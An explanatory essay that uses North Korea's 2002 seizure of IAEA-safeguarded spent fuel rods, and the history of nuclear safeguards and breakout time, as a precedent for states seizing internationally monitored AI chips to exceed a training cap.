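# North Korea's seizure of safeguarded nuclear material as a precedent for compute breakout

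## Nuclear safeguards, warning time and AI chips

In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals on about 8,000 spent nuclear fuel rods and expelled the international inspectors who had monitored them for eight years. It then announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. Some proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) development would put specialised AI chips in declared data centres under international monitoring. A government with such a data centre in its territory could in principle seize the chips, as North Korea seized the fuel.

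Timing largely determines how useful the nuclear case is as a guide to that risk. A state needs time to turn what it has seized into what the treaty forbids, and other states need time to notice and then to respond. Physicists and diplomats have argued over these intervals since 1946, and most of the concepts they developed also apply to chips.

### What safeguards do

The inspectors whom North Korea expelled worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons keeps physical possession of its nuclear material, but declares what it holds and where, and admits inspectors to check the declaration.

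In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA says safeguards are meant to verify states' commitments and deter violations "through the risk of early detection", though it acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the technical objective from the standard agreement between the agency and NPT members, which is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Neither statement makes the agency responsible for holding on to the material, and an inspector who finds a fuel rod missing reports the loss.

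A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but it can easily be cut with bolt cutters. It joins the container's movable parts, so nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. The simpler kind is a loop of wire or optical fibre with unique markings, which an inspector compares with the agency's records. The more elaborate kind has a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening, and the agency can read some of these remotely.

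Cameras monitor the material between inspectors' visits. Together with seals, they preserve what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, which lets inspectors who measured a stock of fuel last year treat it as the same stock this year without measuring it again. If the state agrees, the equipment can also send its data to IAEA headquarters in Vienna.

Inspectors can settle what the monitoring devices leave uncertain. Seals can break by accident or in an emergency as well as through theft, so the IAEA resolves a broken-seal alarm by checking the material itself. With spent fuel in a pond, for example, inspectors can look for the faint blue glow that irradiated fuel produces in water, which distinguishes real fuel from dummies. An inspector who lives at the site can make that check without waiting for a flight or a visa. A state that wants to remove a resident inspector also has to expel them,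 and other governments will hear about it.

Much of this equipment is meant to defeat concealment. The IAEA lists the methods it expects, including false records, interference with cameras, dummy fuel elements, and material borrowed from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Seals and cameras raise the odds of discovering a breach that a state wants to hide, and the fear of discovery may be enough to deter it. A state that has decided to act openly has no such fear, so the seals and cameras can only establish when the breach began.

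### Seizure in the plans of 1946

The worry about open seizure is older than the IAEA. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson, which appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal. The consultants concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that no treaty could work if it left dangerous plants in national hands and relied on inspectors alone. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to run the uranium mines, the reactors that make plutonium, the separation plants and the stockpiles. Any national operation of this kind would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove a motive.

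But the Authority's plants would have to stand on some nation's territory, and the consultants acknowledged that it could not defend them "from the overwhelming power of the nation in which they are situated". They wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable, though it would be "little more than a token". For protection, they proposed instead that the charter spread plants and stockpiles among nations according to a plan, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would face others with similar plants on theirs. The consultants also wanted plants designed to pose as little danger as possible, small stocks, and material kept where practicable in a diluted or "denatured" form unfit for bombs.

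These measures were meant to gain time. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called a seizure "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal" and estimated that the state would then need "a year or more" to produce enough atomic weapons to significantly influence the outcome of a war. According to the report's chapter on the transition to international control, the United States could use that time to take over the facilities on its own territory and "prepare for atomic warfare".

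The consultants estimated the time needed to build a useful arsenal, which is longer than the time needed to build a first bomb. Their estimate holds only if stocks are small and plants are hard to convert. They counted on the other powers being able to match the offender, not on anyone recovering the seized plant. The other powers' ability to respond would have been little comfort to a country without a plant of its own.

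Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, also wanted violators punished. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists seizure of the Authority's plants among five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance. Baruch thought a state might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and "perhaps even in a much shorter time" if it had prepared in secret. He presumed no nation would start a war with a single bomb, but he did not think the Security Council would have time for a long debate. Under the United Nations Charter, the Council could punish a violator only if all five great powers agreed, and any of the five might be the violator. Baruch therefore asked for "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

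Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that after Baruch's speech, delegates talking among themselves criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained when his proposal came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme. The safeguards system that governments later built kept mainly the danger signal from the protections proposed in 1946. It leaves plants and material with individual states, does not try to maintain a balance among those states, and refers violations to the Security Council, where the veto still applies.

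### How the IAEA measures time

The IAEA had to decide how early a danger signal must come to be useful. It starts from the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out the manufacture of one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

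The next figure is conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal components for a weapon. The less the material resembles bomb metal, the longer this takes. Plutonium metal needs only casting and machining. Plutonium in spent fuel (fuel already used in a reactor) is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so a state must first separate it chemically, a step called reprocessing, and then convert it to metal.

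The IAEA used the conversion times to set timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon its inspections should reveal that a significant quantity is missing. Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, quotes the goals from the edition of the glossary in use in 2005. These goals apply to states where the IAEA has been unable to conclude that no undeclared material or activity exists.

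| Starting material | Conversion time (IAEA) | Timeliness goal (quoted by Cochran) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | One year |

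The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The figures leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. Cochran checked the shortest conversion time against history and found it sound because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

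For spent fuel, warning time depends mostly on whether the state already has a reprocessing plant. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study that estimated a small, crude plant would take four to six months to build and would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. A state that has to build a plant first therefore gives others perhaps half a year of warning. North Korea did not have to build one first. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that the country began building a plant with "a sizeable reprocessing capacity" at the same site around 1987.

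Cochran's main complaint is that the detection goals are too long. The one-month goal for metal and pure compounds exceeds the conversion time, so an inspectorate that met it exactly could discover the loss after the weapon components were finished. For spent fuel, the goal equals the longest estimated conversion time, which leaves no margin. He says limited resources and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. He considers the significant quantities too high as well, by a factor of about eight. His organisation estimates that a technically advanced state could build a 20-kiloton weapon, somewhat more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, with 3 kg of plutonium. If so, 8 kg is enough for two weapons, and a state could have its first one sooner.

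The technical advisers who proposed the detection goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and did not mean them as a promise that someone would act in time. The IAEA has since moved towards setting targets for each state according to the routes by which that state could obtain weapons material. This change does not affect Cochran's argument, which does not depend on the inspection schedule. He considers even the conversion times too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon. For the fastest materials, he argues, the components would be ready before IAEA staff could write their report and pass it through the agency's governing board to the Security Council.

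### The route to the Security Council, and the way out of the treaty

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out that route. Inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state is in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, it calls on the state to remedy the violation. The Board must also report the finding to the Security Council, but the Council is not obliged to take any particular action.

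An earlier dispute with North Korea suggests how long an international response can take. According to the IAEA, its Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which on 11 May called on North Korea to comply. Those forty days are several times the conversion time for plutonium metal and a good part of the one to three months for spent fuel. The Council's call imposed no sanctions, which would have needed a further decision and then time to take effect.

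A state can also leave the NPT. Article X.1 gives every party the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the events "it regards as having jeopardised its supreme interests". The withdrawing state therefore judges for itself whether the events meet this condition. Article X does not require it to hand back material or equipment that it acquired as a member.

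The safeguards agreements that NPT members sign with the IAEA stay in force only while the state remains a party to the treaty. Once a valid withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to admit inspectors under its agreement, but the fuel is still there. The main protection for other states is then the three months' notice required for withdrawal. The notice gives them a head start if the withdrawing state leaves the seals alone until it expires. If that state starts work on the fuel the day it gives notice, the notice period is almost exactly as long as the IAEA's upper estimate of the time needed to turn spent fuel into weapon components.

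### Breakout time, warning time and response time

An open or sudden dash for the prohibited result is known as breakout, as distinct from a violation that the state tries to keep secret throughout. Four quantities describe it. The breakout time *B* runs from the first breach to the prohibited result. The detection delay *D* runs from the first breach to the moment when other states know of it. What is left is the warning time:

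*W* = *B* − *D*

The response time *R* is how long other states need, after learning of a breakout, to choose a response and carry it far enough to stop the breakout. Warning helps only if *W* is greater than *R*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a state with spent fuel and a reprocessing plant needs 90 days to make its first weapon components. Inspectors visit at intervals and discover the removal after 20 days, so the warning time is 70 days. Other governments need 30 days to agree on an embargo and another 70 for it to take effect, so their response takes 100 days and comes 30 days too late. Resident inspectors with live cameras could detect the removal immediately and raise the warning time to 90 days, but the embargo would still come 10 days late. More spending on monitoring cannot close that gap, because once the breach has begun, the warning time cannot exceed the 90 days the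 state needs. If the governments had agreed on the embargo beforehand and cut their response time to 60 days, even periodic inspections would have given them enough warning.

The consultants of 1946 tried to lengthen *B* by keeping stocks small and material diluted, and Baruch tried to shorten *R* by fixing penalties in advance and removing the veto. The IAEA's seals, cameras and inspectors serve almost entirely to shorten *D*. Better inspection helps least in an open seizure, because *D* is already close to zero.

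The inequality simplifies the problem. Other states have to estimate *B*, and a state that has secretly practised the later steps will need less time than they think. *R* depends on political will as much as on logistics, and it has no upper limit if governments decide they can accept the result. But warning can also achieve more than the inequality suggests, because a state that expects others to act in time has less reason to begin. This deterrence leaves no trace, so the historical record probably understates what warning achieves.

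### AI chips and training computation

Applying the same quantities to AI requires knowing what the chips do. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjust these numbers step by step until the model performs well. One complete training process is called a training run. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips are housed in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling and connect the chips so that they can work on a single task.

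The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it takes. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion of them a second on 16-bit numbers, and analysts often express the capacity of a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents. The total for a run is

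*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, *u* the fraction of that speed that the developers achieve in practice, and *t* the duration. A thousand H100s that run for 30 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand would do it in three days, if the work divided perfectly among them. The time that a given run takes therefore falls roughly in proportion to the number of chips, and a state that seizes more chips gets its result sooner.

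A training cap is an agreed limit on *C* for any one model. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, mentions such a threshold as one way to identify training runs that need outside approval. Baker notes that governments would ideally update it, since better algorithms may achieve dangerous results with less computation. To check compliance, governments could borrow from nuclear practice. Each state would report its large data centres, and inspectors would verify that the chips were there and were used only as the agreement allowed.

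Baker is fairly optimistic that this could work. After comparing several nuclear verification systems, he argues that substantial preparation would reduce the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips to a level that states have managed before. He finds that the strongest nuclear systems had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. However, Baker says he considers only verification. By his measure, a seizure carried out in front of inspectors would count as a success because it was detected, so his optimism applies to *D* and doesn't settle *B* or *R*.

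In a compute breakout, the host state, where the chips are located, takes monitored chips out of supervision and uses them beyond the agreed limits. *B* is then the time from the first interference with monitoring to a finished model that exceeds the training cap. It is harder to define than its nuclear counterpart, because a significant quantity of plutonium has some relation, though a disputed one, to the physics of an explosion, whereas negotiators would choose the training cap. A model trained with one per cent more computation than the cap allows would hardly differ from a legal one, so an estimate of *B* for chips has to specify how far past the cap the state intends to go.

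## North Korea's spent fuel under seal, 1985 to 2002

The fuel that North Korea seized in December 2002 came from a reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The Soviet Union had helped set up the complex and supplied a research reactor for it. North Korea accepted IAEA safeguards on that reactor only under Soviet pressure, according to a Brookings history of the crisis (2016). In 1979 North Korea began building a second reactor on its own, and this was the one that later produced the seized fuel. It generated only 5 megawatts of electricity, but it ran on natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons, a design well suited to making plutonium for weapons. It started operating in 1986.

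North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA did not enter into force until 10 April 1992. A 1977 agreement covered only the research reactor and one other small installation. The new reactor therefore ran for about six years without inspection, and the inspectors who arrived in May 1992 had to check past activity that none of them had observed.

### The plutonium that did not match

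North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and let inspectors take samples of the resulting plutonium and liquid waste. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, cites unverified public accounts that put the declared plutonium at about 90 grams, from defective fuel rods. That is roughly one per cent of a significant quantity.

The isotopic makeup of plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Uranium fuel first forms plutonium-239, and the longer the fuel stays in, the more of that plutonium turns into heavier isotopes. Laboratories can therefore compare a sample with the operating history a state has declared. Reprocessing waste contains other products of the same irradiation, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should be consistent with the same irradiation history.

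The IAEA found the first inconsistencies in North Korea's declaration in July 1992. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel, and the plutonium and waste could not both have come from the one declared batch. The agency concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel on several occasions since 1989, but the samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. In January 1993 IAEA officials told North Korea that the undeclared amount might be "grams or kilograms", which could mean anything from enough for a laboratory experiment to much of the plutonium needed for a bomb.

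Older waste might have narrowed the range, and the IAEA had reason to think North Korea was keeping some at two undeclared sites. In September 1992 inspectors briefly visited one of them, a one-storey building under military control. They later received information that it also had an underground level, which they had not seen. North Korea refused a second visit because the site was military and the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think it relevant to safeguards.

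On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, a procedure that lets the agency seek access to places outside its routine inspections when it considers a state's own information inadequate. The Board of Governors called access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea replied that it was reserving its decision, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT.

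The IAEA answered that its safeguards agreement with North Korea remained in force until the three months' notice ran out, but North Korea still refused to receive inspection teams. During the notice period, the IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance and the Security Council called on it to comply. In June North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal. Kerr's *North Korea Chronology* dates the suspension to one day before the withdrawal would have become binding. Article X has no rule on whether a suspended notice lapses or can resume where it stopped, and North Korea used this gap in 2003.

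### The unloading of the reactor

For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain the agency's seals and cameras. By December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that this work no longer gave meaningful assurance that the country's declared installations were peaceful.

The fuel inside the reactor remained a good source of evidence about the past. North Korea claimed that it was still the reactor's first load. If operators had secretly replaced part of that load in 1989 and extracted plutonium from the old rods, the replacement rods would show signs of having spent less time in the reactor. Inspectors could detect this by measuring the rods, but only if they knew where each one had been in the reactor, because irradiation also varies with position. The IAEA therefore proposed to select rods as they came out, keep them apart and secure them for later measurement.

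In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor hastily and without accepting these arrangements. The IAEA reported that the result was "irreversible" and had seriously eroded its ability to determine whether the country had declared all its plutonium. On 10 June the Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea. Three days later North Korea withdrew from the IAEA but remained in the NPT.

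The unloading also made a much larger stock of plutonium available for reprocessing. No one could extract plutonium from the fuel while it was in a running reactor. Once the fuel was in a cooling pond, the IAEA's estimate of one to three months for turning spent fuel into weapon components became relevant.

### How much plutonium the rods contained

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997) describes a stock of about 8,000 rods, totaling 50,000 kg of spent fuel and containing an estimated 25 kg of plutonium. In the years that followed, inspectors confirmed that the rods were real irradiated fuel, but North Korea did not let them measure the plutonium inside.

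Estimates of how many weapons the rods could yield vary more widely. The Congressional Research Service (2001) estimated four or five. Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official in 1994, wrote of six bombs' worth in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), in a 2002 report that Kerr quotes, said only that the rods held enough for "several more" weapons.

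Much of this spread could come from different assumptions about how much plutonium a weapon needs. Dividing 25 kg by the IAEA's 8 kg gives three weapons, while dividing it by the 3 kg that Cochran's organisation considered sufficient for an advanced designer gives eight. Carter's figure of six weapons implies about 4 kg each. Losses in reprocessing would lower all these numbers somewhat.

The CIA estimated separately that North Korea had produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons before 1994. The dispute over the samples concerned this plutonium, which inspectors never found. Other states therefore had to decide what to do about the rods knowing that North Korea might already have a weapon.

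### The strike that the Pentagon planned

In the first half of 1994 William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense, had his staff prepare an attack on Yongbyon with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. According to The Daily Beast, he thought it could go ahead at a few days' notice with little risk of American casualties during the raid itself. Ashton Carter, who worked on the plan, recalled in Harvard Magazine that the planners were confident they could collapse the reactor and entomb the plutonium without spreading radioactive material downwind. He believed the strike would set North Korea's nuclear ambitions back many years.

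Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, expected less from a strike. "No one thought that this would stop the North Korean nuclear weapons program," he says in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. He saw a strike as a way to hurt North Korea enough to bring it back to negotiations. His view is closer to Carter's than it seems, because Carter was judging the damage to Yongbyon, and bombing Yongbyon could not destroy plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden elsewhere.

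The planners worried most that the strike would start a war. North Korea had a large army near the border and could shell Seoul. The Pentagon estimated that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American service members in the first three months and cause 490,000 South Korean military casualties, according to a Don Oberdorfer book cited in The Philippine Star (2017). Those figures exclude civilians. PBS reports that as many as a million people could have died. All these estimates are for a general war. Nobody could know whether a limited strike would lead to one, but Perry expected North Korea to retaliate and feared that the fighting would spread.

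South Korea, the ally that would have suffered most, opposed risking war. In April 1994 its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that if there was another war, "the country will be totally wiped out", according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) published. Perry eventually decided against the strike, as he explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017).

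The alternative was sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as a declaration of war. On 16 June President Bill Clinton decided to send substantial reinforcements to South Korea. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that this precaution was likely to make North Korea mobilise and risked a war neither side intended. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang that month, and his visit defused the crisis and led to negotiations.

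The Americans had enough warning time for a strike. Perry and Ashton Carter later estimated that North Korea had been a few months from extracting the plutonium, according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, and the aircraft and missiles needed only days. The Americans also knew exactly where the fuel was. A strike was the only response that was fast enough, but its likely consequences stopped them, and earlier warning would have done little to make those consequences less severe.

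### The terms of the Agreed Framework

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The table summarises the text, which the IAEA circulated as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). The table also includes the timetable for removing the fuel, which comes from a supply agreement of December 1995.

| Subject | Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|---|
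| Freeze | North Korea stops running the 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory, and stops building two larger reactors | Within one month |
| New reactors | The United States arranges two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts | Target date of 2003 |
| Fuel oil | The United States arranges deliveries that rise to 500,000 tons a year | Until the first new reactor is complete |
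| Political relations | Both sides reduce trade barriers and open liaison offices; the United States gives assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Trade steps within three months |
| Past plutonium | North Korea complies fully with its safeguards agreement, including checks on its 1992 declaration | After much of the reactor project is complete, before delivery of key nuclear components |
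| Spent fuel | Both sides arrange safe storage, then disposal without reprocessing in North Korea | Removal begins with delivery of those components and ends when the first new reactor is complete |
| Dismantling | North Korea dismantles the frozen facilities | Complete when both new reactors are complete |

The two unfinished reactors were the larger long-term danger. According to Gallucci, their spent fuel would have contained about 200 kg of plutonium a year, enough for nearly 30 bombs by the Congressional Research Service's estimate. The light-water reactors that were to replace them would also have made some plutonium, but in a form less convenient for weapons. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to build the replacements for about $4 billion, most of it from South Korea and Japan.

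The Agreed Framework, which GAO described as a nonbinding political agreement, was not legally enforceable, so each side depended on the other wanting to take the next step. North Korea would give up its most valuable assets only once the new reactors were well advanced. According to American officials familiar with the negotiations, it saw the delay in checking its past plutonium production as leverage to make the United States keep its promises. Keeping the spent fuel in the country until the reactor components arrived would have given it the same leverage.

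When the final round of talks opened in September 1994, Gallucci, for the American side, stressed the need to remove the spent fuel as soon as possible, according to a cable in the National Security Archive collection. The talks instead gave North Korea at least five years before it had to consent to removal, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1997, GAO auditors expected removal to begin between 2001 and 2004.

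### What the inspectors could see

The IAEA began monitoring the freeze in November 1994 and kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously. They put seals on equipment throughout the frozen facilities, ran video cameras, and could inspect some unsealed areas with 20 minutes to an hour of notice. A few times a year they photographed the unfinished reactors and compared the pictures with earlier ones. The agency was confident that operations and construction had stopped.

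The agency's access to other evidence was much worse. GAO lists the restrictions that still applied in 1998. Besides keeping inspectors from measuring the plutonium in the rods, North Korea would not let them install instruments on the tanks of liquid waste at the reprocessing plant. The tanks were connected by pipes that inspectors could not reach, so inspectors could not rule out that someone was changing the contents. North Korea also refused to let them wipe surfaces to test for radioactive traces, and it allowed visits to some support buildings only case by case. The agency could not confirm North Korea's claim that it had made about half the graphite blocks for one unfinished reactor and none for the other.

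In many of these refusals, North Korea was withholding information about its past nuclear activities. It argued that it did not have to settle such questions until the new reactors were well advanced, and the Agreed Framework's timetable supported this position. Meanwhile, some of the radioactive substances that could have revealed the rods' history were decaying. The IAEA also believed that the safeguards agreement was the basis for its monitoring, while North Korea said the only basis was the Agreed Framework. If North Korea was right, the inspectors would have to leave the frozen plants when the Framework ended.

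The rule on the reprocessing plant mattered more for breakout time. The plant separated plutonium in machines known as mixer-settlers, which North Korea told the IAEA needed frequent maintenance to stay usable in case the Agreed Framework collapsed. The agency therefore left them unsealed and let operators run them briefly each month while inspectors watched. Inspectors could not be sure that the operators kept to the limit, so in 1996 the agency persuaded North Korea to let it demonstrate sensors to detect when the machines were running. Even with perfect monitoring, North Korea could keep the plant ready to process the fuel.

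### Canning the fuel and leaving it in place

The fuel rods had a casing of magnesium alloy that corrodes easily, and by 1997 many rods had lost some or all of it. The US Department of Energy spent about $26 million to pack the rods into canisters for safe storage. Work began in April 1996, and the team had canned about 95 per cent of the fuel by the end of January 1998.

Canning the spent fuel solved a safety problem and made the stock easier to monitor. It also weakened one excuse for reprocessing, because North Korea could no longer claim as easily that the fuel was decaying and had to be treated on the spot. But the canisters remained close to the reprocessing plant, and opening them to get the plutonium would take much less work than building a plant or making new fuel.

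Shipping the fuel abroad was technically plausible. British and French companies had experience with this type of fuel, and both had expressed interest in reprocessing it. GAO reports that the British company, BNFL, estimated that transport, reprocessing and up to five years' storage would cost $50 million to $100 million if the fuel was still safe to move. That was at most 2.5 per cent of the expected price of the new reactors. The companies' normal terms were to eventually return separated plutonium to its country of origin, so someone else would have had to take responsibility for it. Other governments could probably have dealt with these difficulties if North Korea had agreed to let the fuel go.

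The first argument for the Agreed Framework is that for eight years North Korea extracted no plutonium from the rods, which inspectors could confirm, and produced no new plutonium at Yongbyon. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) judged that the deal had achieved its most important purpose, freezing the known programme. Ashton Carter estimated in 2003 that without the freeze North Korea could have had enough plutonium for about 50 bombs. His estimate depends on how quickly the country could have finished its larger reactors, and the shortage of graphite blocks, if genuine, suggests that they were behind schedule. Once finished, however, the two reactors would have produced that amount in less than two years of full operation at Gallucci's rate of production.

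American officials also argued that the United States would lose little if North Korea backed out. They told GAO that North Korea would have received some oil and help with storing its fuel, and would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. In this argument they did not count the rods, the reprocessing plant and the earlier plutonium, which were all still in the country. North Korea could therefore resume roughly where it had stopped in June 1994, perhaps only months from its first weapon components.

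Critics at the time focused on the earlier plutonium, saying that postponing the checks rewarded North Korea for breaking its obligations and damaged the IAEA's authority. Officials replied that North Korea would not move on this point and that the deal was the best available. The deal also provided no regular inspections outside Yongbyon, where North Korea could work on weapon design or enrich uranium. Ashton Carter accepted these limits but defended the freeze, which he considered perfectly verified at Yongbyon.

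Both cases are largely right about the rods. The freeze was much better than letting North Korea reprocess them in 1994, and probably better than a war to prevent it. Its weakness was that eight years of compliance did not lengthen the breakout time. A deal that shipped out some of the canisters with each year's oil deliveries would have gradually reduced the stock. No published record shows whether North Korea would have accepted such a schedule, and it had good reason to refuse because every shipment would have reduced its leverage.

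Because the fuel's removal was tied to the reactors, any delay in construction also kept the fuel in North Korea longer. KEDO had trouble paying even for the oil, and it did not start the main construction phase until February 2000. The IAEA had to check the 1992 declaration before the key components could arrive. It said in September 2000 that it would need three to four years to do this, but North Korea would not discuss a programme for the work. Builders poured the first concrete for a reactor on 7 August 2002. By then KEDO expected to deliver the first key components in mid-2005, so the fuel was not due to start leaving for almost three more years.

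## The removal of the seals and the withdrawal from the treaty, 2002 to 2003

The Agreed Framework began to collapse in October 2002, two months after builders poured the first concrete for a new reactor. James Kelly, a US Assistant Secretary of State, confronted North Korean officials with American evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enriched uranium would give North Korea a second route to a bomb, one that did not need the reactor or the fuel rods at Yongbyon.

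American officials said the North Koreans had admitted to the programme, but North Korea denied making any such admission. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* quotes a 27 November broadcast in which North Korea called the charge a "fabrication". North Korea said it had told the Americans only that it was "entitled to possess nuclear weapons" if the United States violated the Agreed Framework.

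On 14 November KEDO, the consortium that supplied the reactors and the fuel oil, suspended the oil deliveries. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002* reports that its board acted under heavy American pressure after South Korea had argued against an immediate cutoff. Under a compromise, one shipment already at sea went ahead, and the oil stopped in December.

The IAEA wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October to ask whether the American report was accurate, and on 29 November its Board of Governors adopted a resolution demanding a reply. The foreign minister answered on 4 December that his government could not accept the resolution, and he did not address the question about enrichment.

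### Who broke the Agreed Framework

Philip Reeker, a State Department spokesman, said North Korea had started enriching uranium for weapons while the United States was abiding by the deal. His remarks appear in *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, a collection of official reactions from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group.

The freeze covered only the plutonium plants at Yongbyon. But North Korea had also promised in the Framework to take steps towards a joint declaration with South Korea on ridding the peninsula of nuclear weapons (du Preez and Potter, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, 2003). The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* concludes that enrichment would have violated the Framework's terms. An undeclared enrichment plant would also have breached the safeguards agreement.

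North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), published a much longer account on 21 January. In it North Korea complained that:

- KEDO had signed the reactor supply contract almost eight months late, and could not deliver a working reactor by 2003.
- The oil had arrived in irregular batches instead of equal monthly shipments.
- The United States had waited until September 1999 to announce any substantial easing of sanctions.
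- The United States had never given the promised assurances against the use of nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush had instead placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and the press had reported that North Korea was on a list of possible nuclear targets.
- The United States was demanding inspections that North Korea did not owe until the turbines and generators for the first reactor had arrived.

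By this account, the oil was the last commitment the United States was still honouring, so its suspension ended the deal.

Much of the complaint about delay is accurate, although 2003 was only a target date. The quarrel over inspections came from a gap in the Framework's timetable, which was consistent with both sides' positions. The White House argued in March 2002 that the IAEA's checks had to begin soon, because they would take years and had to be finished before the key nuclear components arrived. North Korea could reply that the checks were not due until much of the reactor project was complete.

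North Korea's denial of enrichment now looks less credible. Sigal lists press reports that South Korea passed on a defector's information about an enrichment site early in 2002, and that a North Korean buyer ordered aluminium tubes suited to enrichment centrifuges from a German firm that spring. According to the International Peace Institute, North Korea itself was saying by 2010 that it was developing an enrichment programme. None of this establishes how far the work had progressed in 2002.

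The Bush administration was also losing interest in the deal before Kelly's trip. In an account that Sigal cites, a senior official told senators in March 2002 that the president could no longer certify North Korean compliance. When asked for evidence of cheating, the official said there was none. Both governments had probably failed to fully meet the Framework's terms before the oil shipments stopped. Neither had any complaint about the spent fuel, which was still untouched in its storage pond. The fuel lost its protection because the two sides had tied it to a larger bargain that failed for other reasons.

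### Cutting the seals

On 12 December Ri Je Son, the head of North Korea's atomic energy department, wrote to Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General. In *Letter from the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, Ri (2002) announced that his government would lift the freeze the next day because the United States had stopped supplying oil. He asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras from every nuclear facility in the country, and warned that North Korea would act unilaterally if the agency did not.

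The rest of the exchange is in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), which ElBaradei sent to the Board on 30 December. He replied to Ri on the day he received the letter. He did not dispute North Korea's right to restart its reactor, since an NPT member may run one as long as inspectors can account for the nuclear material. He proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts to arrange the move from monitoring a freeze to applying ordinary safeguards at working plants, and asked North Korea to leave the seals and cameras in place until then.

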